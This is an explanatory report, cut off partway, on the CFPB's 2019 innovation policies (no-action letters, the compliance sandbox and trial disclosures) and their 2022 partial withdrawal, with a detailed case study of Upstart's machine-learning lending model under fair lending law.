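# The CFPB's 2019 innovation policies and their partial withdrawal in 2022

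## The Bureau, the credit laws and the programs before 2019

In September 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (the Bureau, or CFPB) issued three policies meant to reduce legal uncertainty for companies with new financial products. The first let the Bureau issue no-action letters, which stated that it would not bring supervisory or enforcement action over conduct a company had described. The second, the Compliance Assistance Sandbox, let the Bureau approve aspects of a product that a firm had described, which shielded that firm from liability under a named law. The third, the trial disclosure policy, let firms test consumer notices that differ from the ones federal rules require. In 2022, under Director Rohit Chopra, the Bureau called the letters and the sandbox ineffective and rescinded both policies, but the trial disclosure policy stayed in force. The Bureau had offered earlier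 versions of the letters and the disclosure trials before 2019, and almost no company had used them.

### The Bureau and the other enforcers

Congress created the Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Its first director, Richard Cordray, told entrepreneurs in a speech that the Bureau writes the rules for consumer finance, examines important institutions for compliance, sues violators, handles complaints and educates consumers (Cordray, 2012, *Prepared Remarks by Richard Cordray on Project Catalyst*). Dodd-Frank also gives the Bureau the objective of seeing that markets "facilitate access and innovation", and the Bureau has cited that phrase as a basis for each of its programs for new products.

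A company that satisfies the Bureau can still face legal action from others. The banking agencies supervise banks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces several consumer credit laws against nonbank lenders. State attorneys general can sue under Dodd-Frank and their own states' statutes. Borrowers can also sue under many of the federal laws for which the Bureau writes the rules.

If the Bureau says only that it will not act against a company, all of these other parties still can. The Bureau can prevent this only where Congress has given it power to declare that a company complies with a law or is exempt from it, because such a declaration leaves no violation of that law to sue over. A firm considering one of the Bureau's programs would want to know which kind of protection it offered.

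### Why a machine-learning lender faces legal doubt

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the Bureau implements it through Regulation B. The rule's purpose clause, in the copy kept by Lexaris, covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The rule also requires lenders to notify applicants of their decisions. An applicant who is turned down is entitled to an adverse action notice giving the specific, principal reasons, and it is not enough for the lender to say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score.

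A lender using a traditional scorecard can identify the reasons for a decision fairly easily, because the scorecard assigns fixed points to a short list of factors and the lender can see where the applicant lost the most. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the others. Different methods of explaining the same decision can produce different lists of reasons, and a lender may not know which list a regulator would accept.

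Disparate impact is a harder problem under ECOA. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes it as liability for lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It does not require proof of intent. From 1977 Regulation B recognized this theory as the "effects test", but its legal support was never secure. The statute does not use the term, and the regulation relied on congressional committee reports instead. The lenders' trade group AFSA (2018) acknowledged that both Regulation B and a Bureau bulletin said the test may apply to credit, but argued that it had no legal basis. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but has never directly decided whether ECOA allows them (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

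That was the law when the Bureau designed its innovation programs, but it has since changed at the federal level. In April 2026, the CFPB (2026) issued a rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. The FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

A lender's model might raise an applicant's score for having attended a college whose former students have repaid their loans well. Two people with the same income and credit history could then get different decisions. The model does not use race, but approval rates may still differ by race because colleges differ in their racial makeup. Under the effects test, the lender would have had to show that scoring education met a legitimate business need. Even then, it could have lost if there was a less discriminatory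 alternative, meaning a different model that served the purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Regulation B did not specify how large a gap was too large, or how much accuracy a lender had to give up to shrink it. The lender also had to give a rejected applicant a reason. "Your college" is specific enough, but it may be misleading if the college counted against the applicant only in combination with an occupation and a loan amount.

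If the lender had chosen the college variable as a stand-in for race, that would be intentional discrimination, which is still unlawful under the 2026 rule, according to Financial Services Perspectives. The doubt is about lenders that had no such purpose.

### Project Catalyst and the trial disclosure policy

Cordray announced Project Catalyst, the Bureau's first program for working with innovators, in Mountain View, California, on November 14, 2012, according to the Bureau's records. The CFPB's *Project Catalyst develops portfolio to support innovation* gives the same month and place. Payments Dive dates the launch to 2014, which may reflect the Bureau's first proposal for no-action letters, published in October of that year.

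Cordray told the audience that regulators often impede innovation because people who want to try something new cannot get straight answers about how existing law applies to it. The Bureau would give a similar explanation in 2019 under different leadership. The project began with outreach and data. At the launch, the CFPB named three firms that had agreed to share anonymized customer data: BillGuard, which flagged questionable card charges, and Plastyc and Simple, which offered alternatives to traditional banking. The announcement mentioned no legal protection for them. American Banker's *CFPB taps Arizona official to lead innovation office* later described Project Catalyst as a way to test products without fear of enforcement, but said that it never gained traction and that some considered it a failure.

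The trial disclosure policy, which the Bureau proposed in December 2012 and put into effect in October 2013, gave companies real legal protection. Dodd-Frank lets the Bureau permit a company to test a disclosure meant to improve on the required one. For an agreed period, the Bureau treats the company as complying with, or exempt from, federal disclosure rules that the Bureau has identified. According to the CFPB's *Policy To Encourage Trial Disclosure Programs* (2013), as long as the company kept to the terms, consumers had no basis to sue under the waived provisions, and neither other federal regulators nor state regulators could bring a case based on those provisions. State disclosure laws stayed in force because the Bureau cannot waive them.

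The Bureau's conditions were fairly modest. It required the name of every company running a test, and it would not approve a disclosure that it expected to weaken consumers' understanding of important information. It would count a new version as an improvement if consumers understood it equally well and it cost less to deliver. The Bureau also rejected consumer groups' request that people be told they were in a test, reasoning that if a notice was labeled as a trial, companies could no longer learn whether people would read it unprompted.

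No trial ever took place. In September 2018 the CFPB acknowledged in its *Policy to Encourage Trial Disclosure Programs* (2018) that it had not permitted a single program in nearly five years. Although the Bureau had offered companies strong legal protection, Womble Bond Dickinson's *BCFP Proposal Would Expand "Sandbox" For Testing Innovative Disclosure Methods* (2018) reported only a handful of applications. Paperwork was probably not the main deterrent, since the Bureau estimated that an application would take two to ten hours. Trade associations had warned before the policy took effect that designing and running a trial would be expensive, and that many companies could not afford one alone. A firm that paid for a successful test would also have improved a form that its competitors could later use.

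### The 2016 no-action letters

In February 2016 the Bureau finalized a policy on no-action letters, which gave much weaker protection. According to the Federal Register (2016), a letter stated only that Bureau staff had "no present intention to recommend initiation of an enforcement or supervisory action" over specified aspects of a product. Their recommendation did not bind the Bureau. Staff could modify or revoke a letter at any time for any reason, though they planned to hear from the company first. If the company had described its product inaccurately or broken a condition, the letter ceased to apply even without being revoked, and staff could recommend action over past conduct.

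A letter also had no force outside the Bureau. Each one was to include a statement that no court or other agency was meant to defer to it. Industry commenters had asked for guidance that would bind other regulators and private challengers, and one concern was that a letter would be of little use to a bank whose own supervisor thought the product illegal. The Bureau made no change. It said it might have the power to issue waivers or definitive interpretations in some circumstances, but that these letters would be neither.

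Applicants had to show that it was substantially uncertain how each provision of law at issue applied to their product, and then argue that the product should be treated as lawful anyway. They also had to explain the risks to consumers candidly and describe any data they would share. Some commenters feared that applicants would make their own products targets, since the Bureau would publish a version or summary of successful requests. The Bureau set no deadline for an answer. It would not issue letters to trade associations on behalf of their members, and it expected letters about unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, the broadest of its prohibitions, to be especially uncommon.

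In 2016 the Bureau estimated that it would receive one to three actionable applications a year. The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) described the old policy as designed to produce no more than three letters a year. That goes somewhat beyond the original text, in which the Bureau presented the figure as a forecast based on its talks with companies and promised to accommodate more applications if they came. But the Bureau also said in 2016 that letters would be rare and reserved for exceptional circumstances, so the later description is not unfair.

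In nearly three years the Bureau issued one no-action letter, to the online lender Upstart in September 2017. Mayer Brown's *Bureau Proposes Improvements to Its No-Action Letter Process* (2018) attributed the lack of interest to the demanding application and limited protection that companies found when they looked closely.

### The Office of Innovation and the 2018 proposals

Mick Mulvaney, whom President Trump had made acting director, took up the problem in 2018. According to JD Supra, he said in a speech on May 29 that the Bureau was working with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission on a "regulatory sandbox" for financial technology firms. The office to run the sandbox came out of a restructuring that he announced the same month, according to HousingWire's *Mulvaney Names First Director of CFPB Innovation Office*. By mid-July this office, the Office of Innovation, had taken over the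 work of Project Catalyst.

On July 18 Mulvaney chose Paul Watkins to lead it. Watkins came from the Arizona attorney general's office, where he had been chief counsel of the civil litigation division, responsible for cases including consumer fraud and antitrust. He had also helped write the law that created Arizona's fintech sandbox, the first in any state, and then managed the sandbox.

A sandbox is, roughly, a program that lets firms try out products for a limited time under easier legal conditions, though descriptions differ on what becomes easier. The CFPB's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Announces Director for the Office of Innovation* describes Arizona's sandbox as offering limited market access in exchange for relaxed regulation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB proposes revisions to trial disclosure policy* (2018) describes the same program as testing in a controlled environment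 with reduced regulatory risk, which need not involve relaxing any rule. Withers' *CFPB invites comments for 'Disclosure Sandbox' policy* (2018) observed that the concept was still new and had no precise, accepted meaning.

The office's first proposal, published on September 10, 2018, would have turned the trial disclosure policy into a "Disclosure Sandbox". The Bureau wanted to shorten the application, decide within 60 days, allow two years for most tests and let successful disclosures continue afterwards. Trade associations could apply for their members. The CFPB explained in a post that week that firms already in a state sandbox might be able to join without applying separately to the Bureau. The most interesting part for lenders using machine learning was a footnote that defined disclosures to include adverse action notices, so a lender could in principle have asked to test a new way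 of explaining a rejection.

On December 13 the Bureau proposed changes to its no-action letters in the *Policy on No-Action Letters and the BCFP Product Sandbox* (2018). The Bureau had issued only one letter so far, which the proposal treated as strong evidence that neither the process nor the protection gave firms enough reason to apply. Authorized officials would now issue letters on behalf of the Bureau itself, replacing staff recommendations, and the letters would normally have no time limit. Applicants would no longer have to share data. The proposal introduced a "Product Sandbox", in which firms could also obtain formal approvals or exemptions, usually for two years and with data sharing required. The Bureau defended the revised letters by pointing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had issued scores of no-action letters a year for decades under shorter and less detailed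 procedures.

### Did uncertainty keep useful products off the market?

The CFPB justified both proposals in 2019 by arguing that legal uncertainty can keep useful products from consumers. Laws and rules may predate a product by decades, it said, and a company unsure how they apply may decide not to offer it for fear of examiners' findings, enforcement or private lawsuits. Investors and business partners may stay away for the same reason. Consumers then lose a product that could have been cheaper or better, or that could have reached people whom existing products leave out. The Bureau supported this argument with a quotation from a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which describes how reducing uncertainty can attract new companies, increase competition and lower prices. The quoted passage doesn't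 estimate the size of the effect, and the Bureau named no product that legal uncertainty had kept from consumers.

Most of the consumer groups that opposed the December proposal appeared to accept that uncertainty was real, but they preferred the 2016 policy's cautious way of dealing with it. One group told the Bureau that firms did not really need this help. It said that few technologies lead to products for which the application of a well-established law is in question, and that the vast majority of fintech products fall within known categories and rarely raise new questions of law or policy.

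The Bureau replied only that it disagreed. Its record of one letter in nearly three years could not settle the matter, since the letters might have been worth too little or few firms might have needed them. The case of the lender that scores education does not clearly support either side. Personal loans are among the most familiar financial products, and the legal doubt comes entirely from how the lender decides who receives one.

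## What each of the three 2019 policies offered and required

Director Kathleen Kraninger signed all three policies on September 6, 2019, and they took effect four days later. Each drew on a different power. The letters relied on the Bureau's discretion over whom to examine and sue. The sandbox approvals relied on safe harbors (protections from liability) that Congress had written into three consumer finance laws, and the disclosure trials relied on a waiver power in Dodd-Frank. Firms applied for all three in much the same way.

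The Bureau strongly encouraged firms to talk with the Office of Innovation before filing. It aimed to decide within 60 days of telling a firm that its application was complete, or longer if the firm wanted other regulators involved. Consumer groups thought 60 days was too short for a careful review, while one trade association wanted 30. The Bureau replied that its review would normally begin during the early conversations. It expected to deny few applications, because a firm that sensed a refusal in those conversations could decide not to file or could withdraw. The number of published denials would therefore be a poor measure of how many firms the Bureau had discouraged.

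A firm could later ask to modify the terms of its grant, and the Bureau expected to answer within 30 days. Before ending a grant early, the Bureau planned to tell the firm why, hear its response and usually allow it six months to wind down. It could refuse the six months if the harm to consumers would continue in the meantime.

### No-action letters

A no-action letter under the 2019 policy was a promise from the CFPB itself, rather than the staff recommendation offered under the 2016 policy. Until the Bureau terminated the letter, it would not make supervisory findings or bring a supervisory or enforcement action over the aspects of the product that the letter described. The CFPB made the change to address the fear of "whiplash", in which some staff recommend no action and other staff later take a different view.

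The promise could extend to the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which the 2016 letters were expected to cover only rarely. Trade associations said that a letter without this protection had limited value because claims under the ban are so subjective. Consumer groups objected that the Bureau would be certifying products as fair. The Bureau disagreed, saying that a letter implied only that it had not found the practice unlawful, not that it had found it lawful. Each letter was also to state that it expressed no legal conclusions and did not endorse the product.

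The application had seven items, two of them optional. The firm had to identify itself, describe the product, explain the possible benefits and risks to consumers, and state which legal provisions were at issue and why it needed a letter. It could also request confidential treatment and coordination with other regulators.

The Bureau dropped much of the 2016 application. Firms no longer had to show that the consumer benefit or the legal uncertainty was "substantial", compare their product's risks with those of competing products, or show that the product complied with other federal and state law. The Bureau also stopped asking about pending or threatened investigations and lawsuits over the product or similar ones, and about the regulatory record of the firm's principals over the past ten years. Consumer groups wanted to keep these items, but the Bureau said it would investigate applicants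 itself and consult other regulators.

As in the proposal, no-action letters had no standard end date and required no routine data. Consumer groups had asked for short terms on letters about unfair practices and for regular data on how consumers fared. The Bureau kept the option of setting a time limit and required firms to report material changes to the information they had given it. Firms also had to report any sign that the product was not performing as anticipated, including unexpected harm. The Bureau could still demand information under its ordinary powers, but otherwise it relied on firms to report their own problems. The standard terms included no promise to compensate injured consumers.

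One trade association pointed out that lenders retrain and re-evaluate their machine learning models, so the model in use may soon differ from the one in the letter. It asked for a framework that would allow gradual change without a new application. The Bureau added the modification procedure in response but never defined how much a model could change. It warned only that a firm making significant changes without asking would risk going beyond what its letter covered.

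The Bureau could terminate a letter when that was "necessary or appropriate" to the policy's purposes. Its examples were a firm that broke the terms, a product that did not perform as anticipated, and a new statute or Supreme Court decision that clearly settled the question. After terminating a letter, the Bureau would not pursue the firm for past conduct unless the firm's failure to comply in good faith had caused consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The Bureau expected terminations to be rare. It noted that the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had together issued more than 4,000 such letters since the 1970s, and that each agency appeared to have terminated fewer than 1 percent of its letters.

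### The Compliance Assistance Sandbox

In an approval, unlike in a no-action letter, the Bureau concluded that a described aspect of a product complied with a named law, and it gave its reasons. The policy in the Federal Register (2019) allowed approvals under ECOA, the Truth in Lending Act (TILA) and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA). TILA covers the terms and disclosures of consumer credit, and EFTA covers electronic payments.

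The protection came from the statutes. Under TILA section 130(f), the act's liability provisions do not apply to anything done or omitted in good faith that conforms to an approval or interpretation by an authorized Bureau official. ECOA section 706(e) and EFTA section 916(d) have similar provisions. The policy authorized the head of the Office of Innovation to issue approvals, so an approval signed by that official was enough to trigger the safe harbor.

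Lenders already used this safe harbor through the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B. According to the commentary, a creditor that follows it in good faith has the protection of section 706(e), and anyone may ask for an official interpretation to be added to it. The sandbox offered the same protection to a single company based on the facts in its application, and the company had no protection if those facts were wrong.

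An applicant had to supply more than it would for a no-action letter. It had to explain how the product might further innovation, propose ways to measure the benefit to consumers, identify the legal uncertainty, and argue that the product complied with the law. It also had to propose a duration, any limits on the number of customers or transactions, and a schedule for sharing aggregate data. The Bureau did not define innovation and was willing to consider established technology in a new legal setting, such as delivering required disclosures by mobile phone.

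Approvals would usually last two years. During that time the firm had to report on complaints, default rates or similar measures that could reveal a growing risk of injury. Where appropriate, it also had to commit to compensating consumers for substantial injury, defined as it was for no-action letters. Like a no-action letter, an approval was not an endorsement of the product.

The Bureau planned to terminate an approval if the firm had not substantially complied in good faith with its terms, if the product had not performed as anticipated, or if a new statute or federal court ruling meant the firm could no longer rely on the approval in good faith. Termination affected only future conduct. A firm could seek an extension at least 90 days before expiry, and the Bureau would decide mainly on the basis of the data on consumers. If the data were good, it might write the approved practice into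 its regulations or commentary, where every company could rely on it.

### The exemptions the Bureau dropped

The sandbox proposed in 2018 had also included exemptions by order, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *CFPB Issues Proposed Revisions to No-Action Letter Policy* (2018) noted. An exemption would have freed a firm from a requirement altogether and made it immune from federal, state and private suits based on that requirement.

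The Bureau proposed two kinds of exemption for the sandbox. The first relied on provisions in a few statutes that let the Bureau grant exemptions by order. Consumer groups and a group of state attorneys general pointed out that this power was limited, and the Bureau concluded that the provisions' purposes were too different from the sandbox's. The second would have lifted requirements in the Bureau's regulations that no statute compelled. The critics said the Bureau could do this only by issuing a rule, after meeting whatever standards the statute set.

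The Bureau did not concede the second point and, according to the Federal Register, still considered these exemptions important because they would show in practice whether new technology justified changing a rule. But it accepted that more public feedback would be valuable and promised a separate rulemaking. It also promised a program of interpretive letters, which several industry commenters had requested.

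Without exemptions, the sandbox could only confirm that a product already complied with the law. An approval could not help a firm whose product conflicted with an outdated rule. Consumer groups feared that approvals would be exemptions in practice, and the Bureau replied that they reduced uncertainty but left firms' obligations in place. It added "Compliance Assistance" to the program's name to make the same point.

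### Trial disclosures

A trial disclosure waiver changed what a firm had to do. The policy in the Federal Register (2019) kept the 2013 version's protection, which is based on section 1032(e) of Dodd-Frank, and wrote it into the terms each company would receive. The Bureau also added a promise not to treat the permitted disclosures as unfair, deceptive or abusive.

The applicant described the new disclosure or delivery method, the requirements it wanted waived, the risks to consumers, and how it would measure improvement. It also gave the size, location and nature of the test population and explained how it had chosen those people. Two years would normally be long enough for a test. A firm could test several versions at once, or run a series of short tests, revising the disclosure after each.

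Adverse action notices still qualified. A lender could have tested a notice that told rejected applicants which changes would have improved their chances, and counted how many called with questions or complained. In most cases it would have reported indicators like these to the Bureau after three months and every six months after that. The Bureau could end the trial if the indicators showed a material, adverse effect on consumers' understanding, if the lender broke the terms, or if the law changed.

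The Bureau suggested comparing the results with existing costs, or with payment or response rates at the firm or in its industry. It did not require a control group, so a firm could have credited a new form with an improvement caused by a change in its customers or the economy, unless the Bureau insisted on a better design during its review.

### Templates for groups of firms

In 2018 the Bureau had proposed giving trade associations and service providers provisional letters and approvals that individual companies could join later. Consumer groups and some attorneys general worried that one application might cover thousands of companies whose practices the Bureau had never examined.

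The final policies replaced the provisional grants with templates. A template did not protect anyone or bind the Bureau. It set out terms on which a company could base its own application, which the Bureau expected to process faster but still individually. A template could help a software vendor that might need some sign of the Bureau's view before any bank would agree to test its product. It could also help small firms if a trade association did most of the legal work. A company could take a similar shortcut if its product closely resembled one for which a competitor already had a letter, approval or waiver.

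### Who could still sue

The table compares the protection for a firm that kept to its terms.

| | The Bureau | A state enforcing federal law | A state enforcing its own law | A private borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No-action letter** | No, over the conduct and laws in the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Approval** | Not under the named law | Not under the named law, in the Bureau's view; some states disagreed | Yes | No damages under the named law, but perhaps an injunction |
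| **Trial disclosure waiver** | No, over the permitted disclosures | Not for breaking a waived requirement | Yes | Not for breaking a waived requirement |

Suppose a nonbank lender's model scored applicants partly by their college, and in 2020 a group of rejected Black applicants accused the lender of disparate impact. Regulation B still recognized such claims under the effects test at the time. ECOA lets applicants sue for actual damages individually or as a class, according to Counsel Stack's *Civil liability*.

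A no-action letter covering ECOA would keep the Bureau from acting against the lender, but it would give the lender no defense against the applicants. The letter expressed no legal conclusion, so the court would not learn from it whether the Bureau thought the model lawful. A state attorney general could also sue. So could the FTC, because federal law gives agencies other than the Bureau their own powers to enforce ECOA. The lender would have to defend the model on the merits, and might repeat AFSA's legal objection to such claims and its criticism that the proxy methods used to support them are seriously flawed.

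With an approval under ECOA, the lender could ask the court to dismiss the claim for damages. An approval that covered disparate impact would be hard to get, because the Bureau would have to conclude that the college variable met a legitimate business need and probably that no less discriminatory alternative would meet that need equally well. Both conclusions depend on how the model performs for a particular set of applicants, which can change within two years. If the lender had retrained the model since the approval, the applicants could argue that the approval covered a different model.

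They might also ask for an order to stop using the variable. In FindLaw's copy of ECOA, the provision on equitable and declaratory relief is separate from those on damages, and consumer groups interpret the safe harbor as still allowing such orders. A state could still sue under its own discrimination law. A trial disclosure waiver would not protect against any of these claims, because it would cover only the wording or delivery of the rejection notice.

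### The comments and the Bureau's replies

The Bureau received 31 comments on the no-action letters and 29 on the sandbox. Companies and industry groups sent 15 of the comments on the letters and 17 of those on the sandbox, all supportive. Nearly all the consumer and civil rights groups were opposed. One group of state attorneys general supported both policies, and another opposed both. The 26 comments on trial disclosures divided in much the same way. The longest opposing submission on the letters and sandbox was the National Consumer Law Center's *Comments on Policy on No-Action Letters and the BCFP Product Sandbox* (2019). In it, nine organizations, including Public Citizen and the Center for Responsible Lending, argued that the Bureau was overstating its authority to run the sandbox.

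As part of that dispute, state regulators, consumer advocates and the opposing attorneys general said that an approval could not take away the states' power under section 1042 of Dodd-Frank to enforce federal consumer finance law. The Bureau answered in the Federal Register that a power to enforce the law did not include a power to decide what it meant. It said that companies already relied on its official commentaries as a safe harbor, and no state had claimed that the safe harbor did not bind it. The Bureau had also exempted small mortgage servicers from sending periodic statements, and no one thought that states could sue them for not doing so. These examples support the general principle, but they involve rules for whole classes of companies, usually adopted after public comment. An approval would apply to one company, and the public would first hear of it after the decision.

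The critics also argued that individual grants could amount to new rules, which normally require public notice and comment. The Bureau replied that a letter declining to sue one company leaves the law unchanged for everyone else. It said that the safe harbor statutes let authorized officials issue approvals without making a rule, and that each approval would apply existing law to particular facts. It admitted that calling something an approval would not settle the matter if it worked like a rule. That seems right, so whether an approval amounted to a rule would have depended on how broadly the Bureau wrote it.

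The Bureau had said an approval gave "immunity", which the opponents considered too strong. A firm would have to show that it had acted in good faith and followed the terms, and that the approval came before the conduct. If a court struck down the approval, the firm would lose protection for anything it did afterward. The Bureau called the difference semantic and noted that Congress's reports on TILA had used "immunity", but changed the wording to "safe harbor". It did not separately answer the objection that a court could still order a company to stop, which could cost a lender that depends on one model more than the damages.

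## Who used the programs, and what happened at Upstart and Payactiv

The Bureau granted its first application on September 10, 2019, the day the three policies took effect. The applicant was another federal agency, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which sought protection for over 1,600 housing counseling agencies. These agencies advise people before they buy a home, and lenders could help fund that advice. But the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) bans kickbacks for referrals in the mortgage business. HUD told the Bureau in 2018 that agencies and lenders were not signing funding agreements because they were unsure how RESPA applied. In the letter, as the CFPB summarized it, the Bureau promised not to act under RESPA against agencies that had certain fee-for-service arrangements with lenders.

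HUD had described a real case in which legal doubt kept money from a useful service, which the Bureau had not done in its general argument for the policies. But the service was old, and the doubt had nothing to do with technology.

### The ten applications

The Bureau granted ten applications between September 2019 and the withdrawal in September 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) gives the same total. The CFPB's *Granted applications* lists five no-action letters, four templates and two approvals. These add up to eleven because HUD's one application produced both a letter and a template. The Bureau issued no trial disclosure waivers.

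| Recipient | Grant | Product and law |
|---|---|---|
| HUD, for housing counseling agencies | Letter and template, 2019 | Lenders' payments for counseling, under RESPA |
| Brace Software | Template, 2020 | Online applications for mortgage relief |
| Bank Policy Institute | Template, 2020 | Small-dollar loans from banks |
| Build Commonwealth | Template, 2020 | Employee savings program, under Regulation E, which implements EFTA |
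| Bank of America | Two letters | One for a small-dollar loan called Balance Assist |
| JPMorgan Chase | Letter | Not shown in the Bureau's list |
| Upstart | Letter, 2020 | AI underwriting and pricing, under ECOA and the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| Synchrony Bank | Approval, 2020 | Credit card that starts out secured by a deposit, under TILA |
| Payactiv | Approval, 2020 | Early access to earned wages, under TILA |

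Ten applications in three years was a clear improvement on the 2016 policy, which had produced one letter in more than three and a half years. But four of the eleven grants were templates, which protected nobody, and only six recipients held a letter or an approval. Several of those six were established companies that hardly needed help entering the market. Banking Dive reported after the two approvals that companies had used the Bureau's tools sparingly.

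According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB Introduces New No-Action Letter Templates* (2020), the Bureau introduced two of the templates on May 22, 2020, to encourage pandemic relief programs as well as new products. Brace had put a standard form for struggling mortgage borrowers online, and its template was for mortgage servicers that might use the platform. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, obtained its template for banks that wanted to offer small loans. The Congressional Research Service described the Institute's template and one of Bank of America's letters as experiments in using cash flow to decide who could borrow.

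The Bureau issued only two approvals, and neither covered AI underwriting under ECOA. Both were under TILA, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues Compliance Assistance Sandbox approval for dual-feature credit card* (2021) for Synchrony's and the Congressional Research Service for Payactiv's. An AI lender accused of discrimination therefore never had an approval to use in court, and the Bureau never had to explain publicly why a particular model complied with ECOA.

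No lender tested an AI adverse action notice under a waiver, although the Bureau had invited such tests in a July 2020 blog post. Lenders could still improve their notices within the existing rules, so some may have experimented without a waiver. The first application the Bureau approved under the trial disclosure policy came from the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), according to Independent Banker's *ICBA urges CFPB to use modified TRID disclosure forms*.

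The Bureau granted that application on November 21, 2023, more than a year after it withdrew the other two policies. The CFPB's *Trial Disclosure Program Waiver Template* (2023) covers mortgage forms for people who borrow to build a home and then keep the loan as an ordinary mortgage. ICBA wanted the forms to show the terms of the two phases separately. To use the template, each lender still had to apply for its own waiver and propose a way to test whether borrowers understood the new forms better.

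### Upstart's first letter

Upstart runs an online platform that banks and other lenders use to find borrowers, judge their risk and set interest rates. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) described a machine-learning model with more than 800 variables, trained on more than 9 million repayment events. The model combined credit records with information such as education and employment history to predict whether a borrower would default or repay early. All the lenders on the platform used the same model, and Upstart had released nine major versions and many minor ones in six years.

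Bureau staff issued the first letter on September 14, 2017. It covered Upstart's model under ECOA and Regulation B and was to last three years (CFPB, 2017). Under the 2016 policy, the letter did not bind the Bureau, and staff took no position on whether the model was lawful.

In return, Upstart accepted a confidential compliance plan. According to the CFPB, it agreed to share information about its applicants, its lending decisions and how it limited risk to consumers. It also had to report whether the model was expanding credit for people whom lenders had traditionally underserved.

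On August 6, 2019, a month before the new policies, the Bureau published some of the results. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary application and credit-file data without machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, and the average annual percentage rate (APR) on approved loans was 16 percent lower. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports larger gains for some groups. Upstart's model approved applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often, and it was 32 percent more likely to approve those under 25.

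Upstart ran the analysis itself, and the Bureau did not replicate it. Upstart also built the traditional model, so the 27 percent does not measure an advantage over any actual competitor. Upstart later told the Bureau that it had replicated the models of three large banks and approved significantly more applicants at the same loss rate, but this too was an internal analysis. The 2019 figures cover only people who came to Upstart. They also combine the effects of the extra data and of machine learning, so a lender could not tell from them whether it would gain anything by using machine learning on ordinary credit files. The Bureau also gave no default rates for the additional borrowers.

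The comparison had a more important limit as evidence about discrimination, because it tested only whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional one. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested, and the Bureau reported no disparities that required further analysis under the compliance plan. But similar increases across groups can leave an existing disparity in place. Suppose the traditional model approved 50 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants. If both figures rose by 25 percent, Upstart's model would approve 62.5 and 50, and Black applicants would still be approved at 80 percent of the white rate.

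The Bureau wrote that neither the letter nor the blog post was an endorsement. Upstart announced the results the same day with the words "According to the CFPB", although the figures were Upstart's own.

### The second letter and its termination

In 2020 Upstart asked for a new letter. It told the Bureau that regulators expected lenders to test their models statistically but had declined to say what results would indicate an unjustified disparate impact. It acknowledged that its model might reject members of protected groups at higher rates without enough business justification, or when a less harmful alternative would have worked. It also reported that its model produced 44 percent more approvals than the traditional model in 2019, up from 27 percent more in 2018.

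The Bureau extended the first letter to December 1, 2020, and issued the second, with a 36-month term, on November 30. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) reported that the new letter covered discrimination under ECOA and Regulation B, including discouraging people from applying, as well as unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

Upstart accepted much closer monitoring than the 2019 policy normally required. It had to test its model periodically for unequal effects and differences in accuracy between groups, and give the Bureau the results. It also had to research less discriminatory alternatives, supply technical reports and give the Bureau access to the code that carried out the testing plan. The most important condition for what followed was that Upstart had to notify the Bureau before making significant changes to the model.

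Upstart's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on December 16, 2020, 16 days after the letter. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters*, issued in January 2025, puts the company's initial market value at $1.88 billion. The timing suggests the letter could have reassured investors, but it does not show how much they cared about it. In 2021 Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform.

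On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it planned to add a significant number of variables to the model. The Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months so that it could respond quickly to market changes. The shorter term would have ended on May 30. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the Bureau treated this as a request to terminate the letter. It issued the termination order on June 8, effective immediately.

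In the order, the Bureau said it "has not endorsed Upstart's model" and had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model violated ECOA. It said that because people might read the letter as an endorsement, it would have to monitor the model more rigorously to keep the letter in force, which would take more time and resources. It agreed with Upstart that such a review would prevent quick business decisions. Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, reported that Upstart attributed its request to changing priorities at the Bureau and the need to keep its risk models accurate.

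The Bureau did not accuse Upstart of breaking the letter's terms. Upstart had given the required notice and chose to change its model promptly rather than keep the letter's protection. The trade association that warned about retrained models in its comments had foreseen this problem. A lender that regularly improves its model needs either quick reviews or permission to make some changes without review, and Upstart's letter did not secure a review quick enough for the company.

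### The independent monitor

While the letter was in force, a law firm was testing Upstart's model under a separate agreement. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges serving mainly minority students. Upstart disputed the findings. Five Democratic senators wrote to the company that month about its use of education data. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, joined the Center in raising concerns.

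Before the testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' average income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one minority group would, on average, count the same as other colleges.

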